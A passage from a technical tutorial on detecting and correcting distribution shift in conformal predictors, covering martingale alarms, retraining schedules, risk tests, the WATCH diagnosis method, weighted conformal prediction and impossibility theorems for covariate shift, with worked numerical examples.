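Vovk and colleagues also used their wine data, with 4,898 whites and 1,599 reds, to compare three alarms. In each of 1,000 simulations they trained a model on 1,000 white wines and ran the Simple Jumper over another 1,000 whites, followed by 1,000 reds. They set the alarm level at 100 for the capital itself, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev-Roberts. These are the median numbers of red wines before the alarm:

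| Score | Capital, level 100 | CUSUM, level 10,000 | Shiryaev-Roberts, level 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed residual, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed residual, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Signed residual, nearest neighbour | 92 | 93 | 86 |
| Signed residual, support vector regression | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Absolute residual, neural network | 88 | 88 | 81 |
| Absolute residual, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
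| Absolute residual, nearest neighbour | 192 | 188 | 172 |
| Absolute residual, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |
| Distance to the nearest training input | 29 | 29 | 27 |

The score matters far more than the alarm procedure. With absolute residuals from support vector regression, at least a quarter of the runs produced no alarm within 1,000 red wines under any of the three procedures. This is a problem for anyone using intervals f(x) ± q, because the signed residuals gave quicker warning but can change without any loss of coverage.

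The procedures nearly tie mostly because of the chosen alarm levels. The Simple Jumper's capital typically falls by a factor of about 50 over the 1,000 observations before the switch to reds, so it then has to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100. CUSUM has to grow up to 10,000-fold. Shiryaev-Roberts sums the capital of many gamblers who started shortly before the switch, so by a rough calculation it needs to grow only about 4,000-fold to reach a million. The switch also came early, and the first column would look much worse if it had come after 10,000 white wines.

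The columns also carry different guarantees. The first column's is a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, CUSUM's is an average run length of at least 10,000, and Shiryaev-Roberts's is an average run length of at least a million. But CUSUM's guarantee is very conservative. In 100,000 simulated streams of a million observations each, with no shift, CUSUM reached a level of 400,000 in only 820. If false alarms come at a steady rate, this implies an average run length of about 120 million, or 300 times the level. The same ratio at a level of 10,000 would give a run length of 3 million, so CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts may have had similar false alarm rates in practice.

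### Variable and fixed retraining schedules

From these parts Vovk and colleagues build two schedules for retraining a model. Both begin with a target lifespan for the model, say a million observations, and share the same groundwork:

1. Split the training data into three folds.
2. For each fold, train a model on the other two and start a martingale on the scores of the fold itself, in random order.
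3. Continue all three martingales on the incoming labelled data.

These three models serve only for monitoring, and users get predictions from a model trained on all the data. Under either schedule, the operator retrains when two of the three martingales reach 100. This rule covers the early period, before the capital has shrunk too far.

The variable schedule also retrains when two of the three Shiryaev-Roberts statistics reach the target lifespan. Without a shift, each should take about a million observations on average to reach it, but the times vary widely. In 100,000 simulations of a single statistic, the time to a false alarm had a mean of 1.125 million observations, a standard deviation of 1.123 million and a median of 781,000. The middle half of the times ran from 320,000 to 1.56 million. These figures closely match an exponential distribution, in which a false alarm is equally likely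 at any moment, however long the model has already run.

The guarantee also covers only each statistic separately, not the two-out-of-three rule. If the three false alarm times were independent and exponential, the second alarm would come, on average, after 5/6 of the mean time for a single statistic, or about 940,000 observations. But the three statistics share the incoming data, so the true figure is probably between this and 1.125 million.

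The fixed schedule suits an organisation that has to plan its retraining. The model runs until its planned date unless the rule on capital gives strong evidence of a shift or two of three CUSUM statistics reach a level set by simulation. The simulation needs only random numbers, because the p-values are uniform without a shift. For a lifespan of a million observations, Vovk and colleagues set the level at 400,000, which a single CUSUM reaches by chance in 0.73% to 0.92% of streams (99.9% confidence interval). If each of the three CUSUMs has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03, so the chance of two or more is at most 1.5%. Adding another 1.5% for the rule on capital gives at most a 3% chance of retraining early when there has been no shift.

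Both schedules are slow to raise an alarm in the middle period. After about 1,000 observations, the capital has shrunk too far to react quickly, and a CUSUM level of 400,000 is needlessly strict so early in the stream. For this period, Vovk and colleagues suggest a rising alarm level of 4n after n observations, which also keeps false alarms below 1% over a million observations. This level is easier to reach than the fixed CUSUM level until n reaches 100,000, and they note that it could replace both other schedules. In the running example, at n = 10,000, the Simple Jumper's CUSUM would need about 150 labels to reach the level of 40,000, while the capital would need at least 600 to reach 100.

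### E-detectors

The wealth argument behind the run length applies to any non-negative statistic whose expected value, whenever one chooses to stop, is at most the expected number of observations so far. The statistic need not use conformal p-values. Shin and colleagues call such a statistic an e-detector, and raising an alarm when it reaches c gives an average run length of at least c. The bound on its expected value has to hold for every distribution that counts as "no change", but the operator can define that set broadly, without assuming that observations are normal or even independent.

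An operator can build an e-detector by starting a new test of the no-change hypothesis at every observation. Each test starts with a capital of 1, and if there is no change, its expected capital is at most 1 at any stopping time. The sum of the capitals is a Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector, and the maximum is a CUSUM e-detector. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum because, at the same alarm level, it never reacts later than the maximum and has the same guarantee. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator who doesn't know the size of the shift can average e-detectors designed for different sizes. Using whichever e-detector has the largest value so far would generally void the guarantee.

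Their example is the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. "No change" meant that the team's expected margin was at most −1 point per game, and the only other assumption was that no margin exceeds 80 points. The detector was set to have an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. It raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

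The same method applies to sequences of wins and losses, so it also works for a coverage record. "No change" means that the chance of a miss, given everything so far, never exceeds 10%. A gambler who expects it to rise to 20% doubles the capital after a miss (20/10) and multiplies it by 0.889 after a hit (80/90). At a 10% miss rate the average factor is 1, and at lower rates it is below 1, so improvements in coverage only make false alarms rarer. At an alarm level of 10,000, the fall to 72.7% coverage takes about 89 labels to detect, not much more than the 78 for a gambler who knew the new miss rate. But the gambler's capital shrinks in the long run at any miss rate below 14.5%, so the fall to 86.5% coverage would usually go undetected for a very long time.

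Shin and colleagues' framework requires the operator to specify in advance which distributions count as normal. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends it to cases where the old and new distributions are both unknown and belong to the same class.

A monitor that uses a coverage record should tolerate a miss rate slightly above the target. With 1,000 calibration scores, a true miss rate of 11% is quite possible without any shift. If the limit were set at the target, the bets would then slightly favour the gambler, and the run length before a false alarm would shrink by a factor of roughly ten. Allowing a miss rate of up to 12% and betting on 25% restores the guarantee for all but unusually bad calibration sets. In the running example, this raises the detection delay from 89 labels to about 110.

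## Deciding whether a shift does harm and what caused it

An alarm from a conformal test martingale means the scores have changed. The operator still has to find out whether the prediction sets now miss too many labels. If they do, the operator also has to find the cause, because reweighting the old calibration scores can restore coverage under some covariate shifts, but a concept shift needs new labels.

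### Testing for a rise in the miss rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. The operator picks a loss between 0 and 1 and a tolerance, which is the rise in average loss (the risk) that they are willing to accept. For a conformal predictor, the natural loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the miss rate. The test has three steps:

1. Before deployment, count the misses on labelled data that played no part in training or calibration. From these, compute an upper confidence bound U on the true miss rate, with a probability of at most δ₁ that the bound is too low.
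2. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound L on the miss rate since deployment. This bound must hold at all times at once, so the probability that it ever exceeds the true rate is at most δ₂.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If the rise stays within the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if one of the two bounds fails, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The guarantee requires independent observations, but it holds for any kind of shift, even if the new data keep drifting. An operator can also test for a relative rise, or skip the first step and use a fixed limit, such as a miss rate of 15%.

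Suppose the predictor in the running example misses 100 of 1,000 labels before deployment, and δ₁ and δ₂ are each 2.5%. The exact binomial bound gives U = 12.0%, so with a tolerance of five percentage points the limit is 17.0%. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how little the losses vary when misses are rare, gives U = 14.3% and a limit of 19.3%.

The lower bound can come from a betting test. To test whether the miss rate could still be 17%, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.61 after each miss and by 0.88 after each hit. If the true rate is 17% or less, the chance of the capital ever reaching 40 is at most 2.5%, by Ville's inequality. Once it reaches 40, the operator can rule out 17% and every lower rate. Running this test for every possible rate gives L, the lowest rate the operator can't yet rule out.

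If the shift comes before the first label and raises the miss rate to 27.3%, the gambler needs about 112 labels to rule out a miss rate of 17%. With Hoeffding's bound, it takes about 197. The number of labels also depends heavily on the tolerance. An operator who tolerates no rise needs about 43, and one who tolerates a rise of ten points needs about 475. All these figures assume the gambler knows the new miss rate, so real tests need more labels.

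A rise in the standard deviation to 1.1 increases the miss rate only to 13.5%, and the test is designed not to flag it. But the test can also fail to flag a miss rate of 16%, which is over the tolerance but under the limit of 17%. More labels after deployment don't close the gap between the tolerance and the limit, because it comes from uncertainty about the old miss rate. Measuring the old rate on 10,000 points instead of 1,000 would lower U to 10.6%.

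### Why a running average reacts slowly to a late shift

When the miss rate varies over time, the test applies to the running risk, the average miss rate since deployment. After a long period with a low miss rate, a recent increase barely changes that average.

Suppose the shift in the running example comes after 1,000 quiet labels. The predictor misses 27.3% of the next 400 labels, but the running miss rate rises to only 14.9%, so by the test's definition there is still no harmful shift. The running rate reaches the 17% limit after about 680 shifted labels, and the lower bound reaches it later. If the shift comes after 10,000 quiet labels instead, the running rate takes about 6,800 shifted labels to reach the limit. At 200 labels a day, that is 34 days, with nearly 1,200 excess misses. After the same 10,000 quiet labels, a harmful episode lasting 1,000 labels would raise the running rate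 to at most 11.6%, so it would never cause an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that e-detectors also use, starting a new test at every observation, and they act on the first alarm. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ, but the computation grows with the square of the number of labels. The e-detector for coverage records from the previous section needs less computation. With its limit raised to 17% and an alarm level of 10,000, it needs roughly 280 labels however late the shift comes, provided its bets suit the new miss rate.

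### Harm is hard to see by eye

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested whether several kinds of corruption raised its error rate by more than ten points. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did so, though it was arguably the mildest change to a human viewer. They got the same result with five separately trained networks.

In the test with foggy photographs, only the thickest fog reliably lowered coverage by more than five percentage points. The test also included a predictor with a stricter coverage target of 95%. Its prediction sets were larger and its coverage fell less in fog, though the thickest fog still caused an alarm.

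Another of their simulations shows that a pure covariate shift can be very harmful. Points near the centre of a circle belong to one class and points near its edge to the other. In the training data, the outer points cover only an arc, so a straight line separates the classes well. After the shift, the outer points lie all around the circle, and the linear model fails even though the rule that assigns labels has not changed. The test detected this after a small number of labels.

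### Correcting a model's labels with a few true ones

Labels limit the speed of all these tests. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more out of each label by having a second model label the rest of the data. At every time step the operator has a few points with true labels and many without, and estimates the miss rate as follows:

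1. The second model labels the unlabelled points, and the operator computes the miss rate as if its labels were true.
2. The model also labels the points that have true labels. The operator computes their miss rate twice, once with each kind of label, and takes the difference.
3. The operator adds this difference to the miss rate from the first step.

Suppose the miss rate calculated from the model's labels is 18% on the unlabelled points and 16% on the labelled points, while the true labels give 26% on the labelled points. The estimate adds the difference between the last two rates to the first, which gives 18 + (26 − 16) = 28%.

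This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the model's average error is the same on both groups of points and cancels out. Bad labels only add noise. To limit the noise, the operator can multiply the model's contribution by a weight η, which may depend on past data but not on the current step. With n true labels and N unlabelled points per step, the best weight is

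η = Cov(true loss, loss under the model's label) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(loss under the model's label))

At this weight, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N) times its variance with true labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two losses. With 15 unlabelled points for every true label, using a perfect model is equivalent to having 16 times as many true labels, while using a model with ρ = 0.7 is equivalent to having only about 1.8 times as many.

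The operator feeds these estimates into the same test as before, with the same kind of limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues call this limit assumption-free. It assumes nothing about the second model or the shift, but it requires at least one true label per step, and the labelled points must be a random sample of the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. Otherwise the correction could be badly wrong for the unlabelled points.

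Each step of the experiments supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled points. The permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, much higher than the 1% used for the martingales in earlier sections. In one task, which was image classification under gradually increasing noise, the true risk passed the limit at about step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the second model's help and at about step 800 with true labels alone. In another task, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the second model's help and at about step 530 with true labels alone.

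The gain depends on the second model. For the question-answering task, Zhang and colleagues tried five labelling models. The strongest, GPT-4.1, brought the alarm forward to step 450, and the weakest brought it forward to step 509. When they fixed η at 1 instead of estimating it from the last 60 steps, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, so its labels gave almost no gain.

The experiments did not test prediction sets. In some experiments, the deployed model supplied the extra labels itself, which worked because the loss was a squared error that reflected the model's confidence. This approach fails for prediction sets when the loss counts misses. A conformal classifier that scores labels by their probability includes the model's most probable label in every non-empty set. The sets would almost never miss the model's own labels, so those labels would carry almost no information about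 the true misses. The operator needs to get labels from a different model or use the probability that the deployed model gives to labels outside the set.

### Testing for harm without any labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) presents a method that needs no true labels after deployment. The method trains an error estimator to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input, then applies the risk test to the predicted errors. The guarantee against false alarms therefore depends on how accurate those predictions remain after the shift. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free methods usually need many samples and rely on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check.

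In the running example, whether this assumption holds depends partly on which of the two possible causes is at work. Suppose the inputs have moved to a region where the standard deviation was always 1.5, and the error estimator had enough labelled points there to learn that the sets miss 27.3% of the time. It will then predict the right miss rate, and the alarm will be justified. But if noise has grown at every input, the estimator will go on predicting 10%, because concept shift can't be detected without labels when the inputs stay the same. The estimator can also overestimate the error. If it predicts large errors for any unfamiliar input, a harmless shift will raise an alarm, and the stated limit on false alarms won't hold.

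In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a different label-free monitor, from Schirmer and colleagues, raised no alarm during the test period. Label-free tests are therefore better for deciding when to collect labels than for certifying that coverage has held.

### Reweighted p-values

None of these tests identifies the cause of a shift. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to do so by running two martingales. The first uses only the inputs, scoring each by its distance to the nearest neighbour. The second uses the predictor's nonconformity scores, with p-values that account for covariate shift.

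An ordinary conformal p-value gives every reference score the same weight. A weighted p-value gives each one a weight proportional to the density ratio at its input, and the weights, including that of the new point, add up to 1:

p = total weight of smaller scores + θ × total weight of equal scores

Here θ and the equal scores mean the same as in an ordinary p-value. If the distribution of labels given inputs is unchanged and the density ratio is correct, this p-value is uniform even though the inputs have shifted.

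Suppose that 40 of 1,000 calibration inputs lie in a region where the standard deviation is 1.5, and that all new inputs now come from that region, with the same distribution within it as before. The new scores tend to be large compared with those of the full calibration set, so the capital of an ordinary martingale grows. The density ratio is zero outside the region, so weighting by it compares the new scores only with the 40 from that region. The new scores are typical of those 40, so the weighted martingale doesn't grow.

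With eight or fewer calibration points in the region, the weighted prediction set contains every label. Such a set always includes the true label, so Prinster and colleagues penalize it by replacing θ with the value that makes the new score look most extreme. The weighted martingale then grows until it raises an alarm.

WATCH works as follows:

1. Both martingales start with equal weights.
2. If the capital of the input martingale reaches a preset level, WATCH begins to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. The classifier's output gives an estimate of the density ratio, which WATCH updates with each new input.
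3. From then on, the main martingale uses weighted p-values, the prediction sets use the same weights, and the calibration set stays fixed.
4. If the capital of the main martingale reaches its alarm level, the operator reads the cause from the state of the two martingales.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No shift found |
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, which the weights have absorbed |
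| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues tried this on data from a survey of medical spending. They created a mild shift by favouring younger and better-educated people after the 500th test point. The unweighted predictor's coverage rose above its 90% target, but an ordinary conformal test martingale still raised an alarm. With weighting, coverage stayed near 90%, the intervals became narrower and there was no alarm. Under an extreme covariate shift and under a concept shift, the martingales followed the pattern in the table. These results are averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often an operator, who gets only one run, would reach the wrong diagnosis.

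### When the diagnosis is wrong

Two shifts can happen together. As winter came, the weather around the Italian air sensor changed and the sensor aged. Both martingales could then grow, in which case the operator would diagnose an extreme covariate shift and might overlook the ageing.

The input martingale can also miss a covariate shift. If traffic moves from one dense region of the inputs to another, the distance to the nearest neighbour may keep the same distribution, so the reweighting never starts. The main martingale may then raise an alarm because the scores in the new region are different, and the table wrongly gives "concept shift". The same error can occur temporarily if the input martingale is slower than the main one.

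A poor estimate of the density ratio may also cause an alarm. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, no straight boundary could separate the new inputs from the old. Logistic regression therefore estimated the ratio badly, coverage rose well above its target, and the main martingale raised an alarm. When a small neural network estimated the ratio instead, the same shift raised no alarm. Prinster and colleagues also describe moderate shifts that cause problems at first but become harmless once the classifier has enough data.

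The logistic regression case also shows that an alarm can occur without harm. The main martingale tests whether the weighted p-values are uniform, which corresponds to correct coverage at every target. Unlike the risk test, it can therefore raise an alarm when sets are too wide, or when coverage is wrong at 50% but right at 90%.

Labels can show whether a shift is a pure covariate shift or a concept shift. The operator picks a region of inputs with plenty of calibration points, labels new cases from it and compares their residuals with the old ones. Under pure covariate shift, residuals for similar inputs should have the same distribution as before. If their standard deviation has risen from 1 to 1.5, 50 labels are enough to detect this 99% of the time with a 5% risk of a false positive, assuming normal residuals and an accurate estimate of the old spread. The region should be small enough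 that the inputs within it are alike. Otherwise, a change in the mix of those inputs could be mistaken for a concept shift.

### A correction to the theory

Ville's inequality limits the false alarms of the weighted martingale only if the next p-value can't be predicted from earlier ones. In the first four versions of their paper, Prinster and colleagues stated that weighted p-values with correct weights are independent for any distribution of the data. They have since corrected this, and report that they found the gap after using Claude Opus 5, a language model, to review the theory.

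The corrected theorem adds an assumption called bag sufficiency. A bag is a collection of values without their order. The assumption is that, given the bag of past observations, the next observation doesn't depend on the order in which they arrived.

The paper proves with a small example that some such assumption is necessary. The first two observations are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. If they are equal, the third is another fair flip. If they differ, the third always equals the second. The sequences (0, 1) and (1, 0) therefore have the same bag but are followed by different third observations.

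With exactly correct weights, each of the three p-values is still uniform on its own. But when the second p-value is above 0.5, the sequence 0, 1 is more likely, so the third p-value tends to be higher and averages 7/12 instead of 1/2. A gambler who bets on a high third p-value only in this case gains 8.3% per bet on average, although nothing has shifted. The gambler's capital is therefore no longer a martingale, and the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

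The correction doesn't affect WATCH's test for covariate shift, because that test already assumes independent observations. But it rules out using the general theorem for data in which order matters, such as hourly temperatures that depend on the hour before, or the behavior of customers who react to the model's latest recommendation. A shift may still depend on past data through the bag, for example when an experimenter chooses the next input using all the results so far, regardless of their order. A single weighted prediction set doesn't need bag sufficiency, since its coverage requires only one uniform p-value.

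WATCH also has a more practical gap. It freezes its calibration set once the reweighting starts, which breaks the guarantee just as it does for an ordinary martingale. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore directly covers only the first weighted p-value. They suggest either drawing a fresh calibration set for every new point, which few operators could do, or assuming that the calibration set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores. Weighting makes that assumption less plausible. In the example with 40 relevant calibration points, a gambler who exploits their sampling error could reach a capital of 100 after about 370 scores without any concept shift. The 1% limit on false alarms is therefore only approximate for WATCH as implemented, and the approximation can be poor after a strong covariate shift.

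### Speed against the risk test

Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly their martingale detects a harmful concept shift. They changed the labels in three datasets 100 observations after deployment and compared WATCH with the risk test, which they ran with a tolerance of zero. These are the mean delays over 200 runs, with weighted prediction sets:

| Dataset | Martingale, 1% false alarms | Risk test, 1% false alarms | Shiryaev-Roberts, run length 20,000 | Restarted risk test, run length 20,000 |
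|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The plain risk test took three to five times as long as the martingale to detect the shift. The version that starts a new test at every observation came much closer, and matched Shiryaev-Roberts on the bike data. This suggests that averaging over labels from before the shift causes much of the plain test's delay. However, the restarted test needs far more computing time. In a similar experiment it took 82 to 216 seconds per run, compared with less than one second for Shiryaev-Roberts.

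Every shift in this comparison was harmful, so the martingale was not penalized for reacting to harmless ones. Experiments with corrupted images included both harmful and harmless shifts. Compared with an ordinary conformal test martingale, WATCH reduced the average number of unnecessary alarms under mild shifts from 25.4 to 7.3 on handwritten digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 on photographs. It missed slightly more harmful shifts on the digits (2.9 compared with 2.4) and slightly fewer on the most corrupted photographs (0.9 compared with 1.2). On those photographs, its mean delay was also shorter, at 130 observations compared with 170.

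The image results are weaker evidence about conformal predictors. Prinster and colleagues mixed some corrupted test images into the validation data to help WATCH estimate its weights, and the coverage they plotted for these experiments was not conformal coverage.

An operator with a steady supply of labels can run both kinds of test on them. The martingale gives the earlier warning, which is a good reason to label more cases and look for a cause. Withdrawing the predictor is a bigger step, so the operator should wait until the risk test, or a large enough random sample of new labels, confirms that the miss rate has risen by more than the tolerance.

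## Recalibrating without new labels

If covariate shift has reduced coverage, the operator may be able to repair the predictor before any new labels arrive. The old scores still show how large the errors are at each input, but the calibration set contains the inputs in the wrong proportions. Weighted conformal prediction, introduced by Tibshirani and colleagues, corrects the proportions by giving some calibration scores more weight than others. WATCH uses the same weights for its p-values.

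### The weighted cutoff

Let w(x) be the density ratio at the input x. For each new input, the operator computes a separate cutoff:

1. Give each calibration point the density ratio at its input as a weight, and give the new input its own weight w(x).
2. Divide all n + 1 weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Go through the calibration scores from the smallest upwards, adding up their weights. The cutoff is the first score at which the sum reaches 1 − α.
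4. If the sum never reaches 1 − α, the cutoff is infinite and the set contains every label.

The new point's score is unknown, so its weight counts as if the score were infinite. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes nothing, so the operator only needs to know the density ratio up to a constant factor.

Suppose a hospital calibrated its recovery-time model on 32 young patients and 8 older ones, and half of its new patients are older. The density ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for young ones, so an older patient counts four times as much as a young one. With weights of 4 and 1, the calibration patients have a total weight of 64. These are the five largest errors:

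| Error in days | Patient | Weight | Total weight of larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Older | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | Older | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | Young | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | Older | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | Young | 1 | 13 |

Without weights, the 90% cutoff is the 37th smallest of the 40 errors, which is 8 days. A new young patient brings the total weight to 65, and at most a tenth of it (6.5) may lie above the cutoff. The patient's own weight takes up 1, leaving 5.5 for calibration patients, so the cutoff is 10 days. A new older patient brings the total to 68. The patient's own weight takes up 4 of the 6.8 allowed above the cutoff, leaving 2.8 for calibration patients, so the cutoff rises to 12 days.

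### Why the weights work, and when the set contains everything

If we shuffle the 40 calibration patients together with the new one and forget which is which, each of the 41 is equally likely to be the new patient when there is no shift. After the shift, each patient's chance is proportional to their density ratio, so each older patient is four times as likely as each young patient to be the new one. The new score is therefore a weighted random draw from the 41 scores, and it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below their weighted 90th percentile.

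Tibshirani and colleagues use this argument to prove that coverage is at least 1 − α for any model and any number of calibration points. The result requires a pure covariate shift, a known density ratio, and a calibration population that could have produced every kind of new input. Like the ordinary guarantee, it holds on average over calibration sets, but it lacks that guarantee's general upper limit close to 1 − α, because a single heavily weighted point can push coverage far above the target.

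The cutoff is infinite when the new input's weight exceeds α/(1 − α) times the total weight of the calibration points. That fraction is one ninth for a 90% target and one nineteenth for a 95% target. If the hospital had calibrated on only 16 young patients and 4 older ones, the total weight would be 32. An older patient's weight of 4 is more than a ninth of that, so the prediction set for any older patient would contain every possible recovery time. When all weights are equal, a finite cutoff for a 90% target requires at least nine calibration points.

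An infinite prediction set is useless, but it counts as covering the true value. A predictor that returned infinite sets for half of its inputs and covered 80% of the rest would have 90% coverage overall. The operator should therefore report how often the predictor returns infinite sets, along with its coverage on the other inputs.

In the earlier example where all new inputs come from a noisy region that supplied 40 of the 1,000 calibration points, only those 40 scores get weight. The cutoff is the 37th smallest of them, which will be near the correct value of 2.467. Average coverage rises from 72.7% to 90.2% without new labels. But with only 40 useful scores, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is 4.6 percentage points, up from 0.95 with 1,000.

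### Estimating the density ratio

The operator rarely knows the density ratio but can estimate it as WATCH does, with a classifier that distinguishes new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), up to a constant. An input with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 1.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on the aircraft-wing data, where the shift had lowered coverage to 82.2%. Weights from the true density ratio raised it to 90.8%, and weights from either logistic regression or random forests raised it to 91.0%. The test was easy for logistic regression because there were only five inputs and Tibshirani and colleagues had created the shift with the kind of formula that logistic regression fits. Random forests sometimes gave much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases, they estimated a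 probability of 1 that an input was new, which would have made its weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Coverage also varied more from one random split to the next than it had without a shift, even with the true weights. Unequal weights make the cutoff depend on fewer points, and the effective sample size estimates how many. For the hospital's 40 patients, the weights add up to 64 and their squares to 160, so the effective sample size is 64²/160 = 25.6. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction without a shift, using only as many calibration points as the effective sample size, coverage varied by almost the same amount, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

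### No guarantee covers every covariate shift

Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, prove that no useful method can guarantee coverage when the density ratio is unknown. In their setting, the operator has labelled data from the old population and unlabelled inputs from the new one, but knows neither the density ratio nor the distribution of labels given inputs. If a method guarantees at least 90% coverage, at some finite sample size, for every covariate shift with continuous data, then its prediction set must include almost every possible label at least 90% of the time. If labels can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite.

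The proof turns the prediction method into a statistical test. Covariate shift means that once the input is known, the label does not depend on which population the point came from. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and it is very hard to test:

1. Take data with labels from both populations. Hide the labels of the new population, run the prediction method, and then reveal the label of one new point that the method has not used. Reject the hypothesis of covariate shift if this label is outside its prediction set.
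2. The method covers at least 90% of new labels under every covariate shift, so this test wrongly rejects the hypothesis at most 10% of the time.
3. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that, with continuous data, a test with this property for every distribution that satisfies conditional independence also rejects at most 10% of the time under every distribution that violates it.
4. Now imagine that all labels in the new population lie very close to some value y. The test still rejects at most 10% of the time, so the prediction sets must contain labels near y at least 90% of the time. The method never sees the new labels, so it would return the same sets whatever those labels were.
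5. This holds for almost every y. The expected length of a set is the chance that it contains each label, added up over all labels. If that chance is at least 90% everywhere on the real line, the sum is infinite.

The third step holds because, with continuous inputs, the old and new data never contain exactly the same input twice. Suppose a house's price depends on the twentieth decimal place of its floor area, and this digit is almost always even among the old houses and almost always odd among the new ones. Price still depends only on the input, so this is a covariate shift, but in a sample of realistic size it looks exactly like a change in the prices of similar houses. Either the density ratio or the distribution of prices for each exact floor area would reveal that the digit matters, which is why knowing either one makes a guarantee possible.

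Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove a related result for training-conditional coverage. If a method guarantees a miss rate of at most 10% for at least 95% of the datasets that could be drawn, then almost every label must be in its prediction sets at least 85% of the time. They note that a similar result holds for discrete labels, so classifiers are also affected.

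The theorem shows that any guarantee has to rule out some covariate shifts by assumption. Weighting may still work on ordinary data, where we don't expect, for example, house prices to depend on the twentieth decimal place of an input.

### What remains possible

If the estimated weights are close to the true density ratio, coverage can't fall far below the target. Suppose the operator estimates the ratio on separate data and scales it to average 1 over the calibration population. Weighted conformal prediction then has its full guarantee for an imaginary population whose density ratio is exactly the estimate. Coverage in the real population can differ from this by at most the total variation distance between the two, which is half the average absolute error of the weights:

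coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

For example, if the hospital estimates that 40% of its new patients are older and the true share is 50%, the weights are 2 for older patients and 0.75 for the others, instead of 2.5 and 0.625. Half the average error in the weights is 0.10, so coverage is at least 80%. This bound is useful only if the operator can limit the error in the weights, and the impossibility theorem rules out doing so for every covariate shift.

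Yang and colleagues reduce the dependence on the weights by also estimating m(t, x), the probability that the score at input x is at most t. The weighted share of old scores that are at most t is one estimate of coverage at cutoff t in the new population, and the average of m(t, x) over the new inputs is another. They combine the two by adding a correction to the second estimate. For each old example, they subtract m(t, x) from 1 if the score is at most t and from 0 otherwise, and the correction is the weighted average of these differences.

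Suppose that at the old cutoff of 1.645, the estimate of m predicts 80% coverage on the new inputs, but the true coverage is 72.7%. If the weights are correct, the weighted old scores show that this prediction is 7.3 points too high, and the correction lowers it to 72.7%. If the estimate of m is correct but the weights are wrong, the correction is zero on average, so the coverage estimate is still right. Statisticians call this double robustness. The operator then chooses the smallest cutoff at which the estimated coverage reaches 90%.

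When both estimates are wrong, the resulting error in coverage is at most the product of their errors, divided by the new inputs' share of the data. With errors of 0.2 and 0.1 and equal numbers of old and new inputs, that is 0.02/0.5, or four percentage points. Yang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, whose error in coverage is of the order of the smaller of two errors, a property that holds only for one kind of score. The new guarantee is asymptotic, so coverage approaches the target as the data grow if at least one of the two estimates approaches the truth, but the operator can't tell how far off coverage is at a given sample size.

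Qiu and colleagues use similar theory for a training-conditional version of the guarantee, which is also asymptotic. They report that their method reached its target coverage in several experiments and in predicting HIV risk in South Africa. In the HIV data, the old data came from urban and rural communities and the new data came from communities on the edges of towns.

A guarantee for finite samples requires a stronger assumption. Sangdon Park and co-authors gave such a guarantee in 2021 for training-conditional coverage. According to Qiu and colleagues, it requires either a known density ratio or a limit on how abruptly the ratio can change, which they say may not always be practical. Such a limit rules out the example with the twentieth decimal place. If the ratio is nearly constant among houses of similar size, the operator can roughly estimate it from the numbers of old and new houses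 of that size. But the operator has to choose the limit and cannot verify it from the data.

Park and co-authors use rejection sampling, keeping each calibration point with probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest possible ratio. The hospital would keep all 8 older patients and about 8 of the 32 young ones. These roughly 16 patients resemble a sample from the new population, so ordinary conformal prediction applies to them, as does its training-conditional guarantee. This method uses less of the data than weighting, which had an effective sample size of 25.6.

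### Weights that collapse

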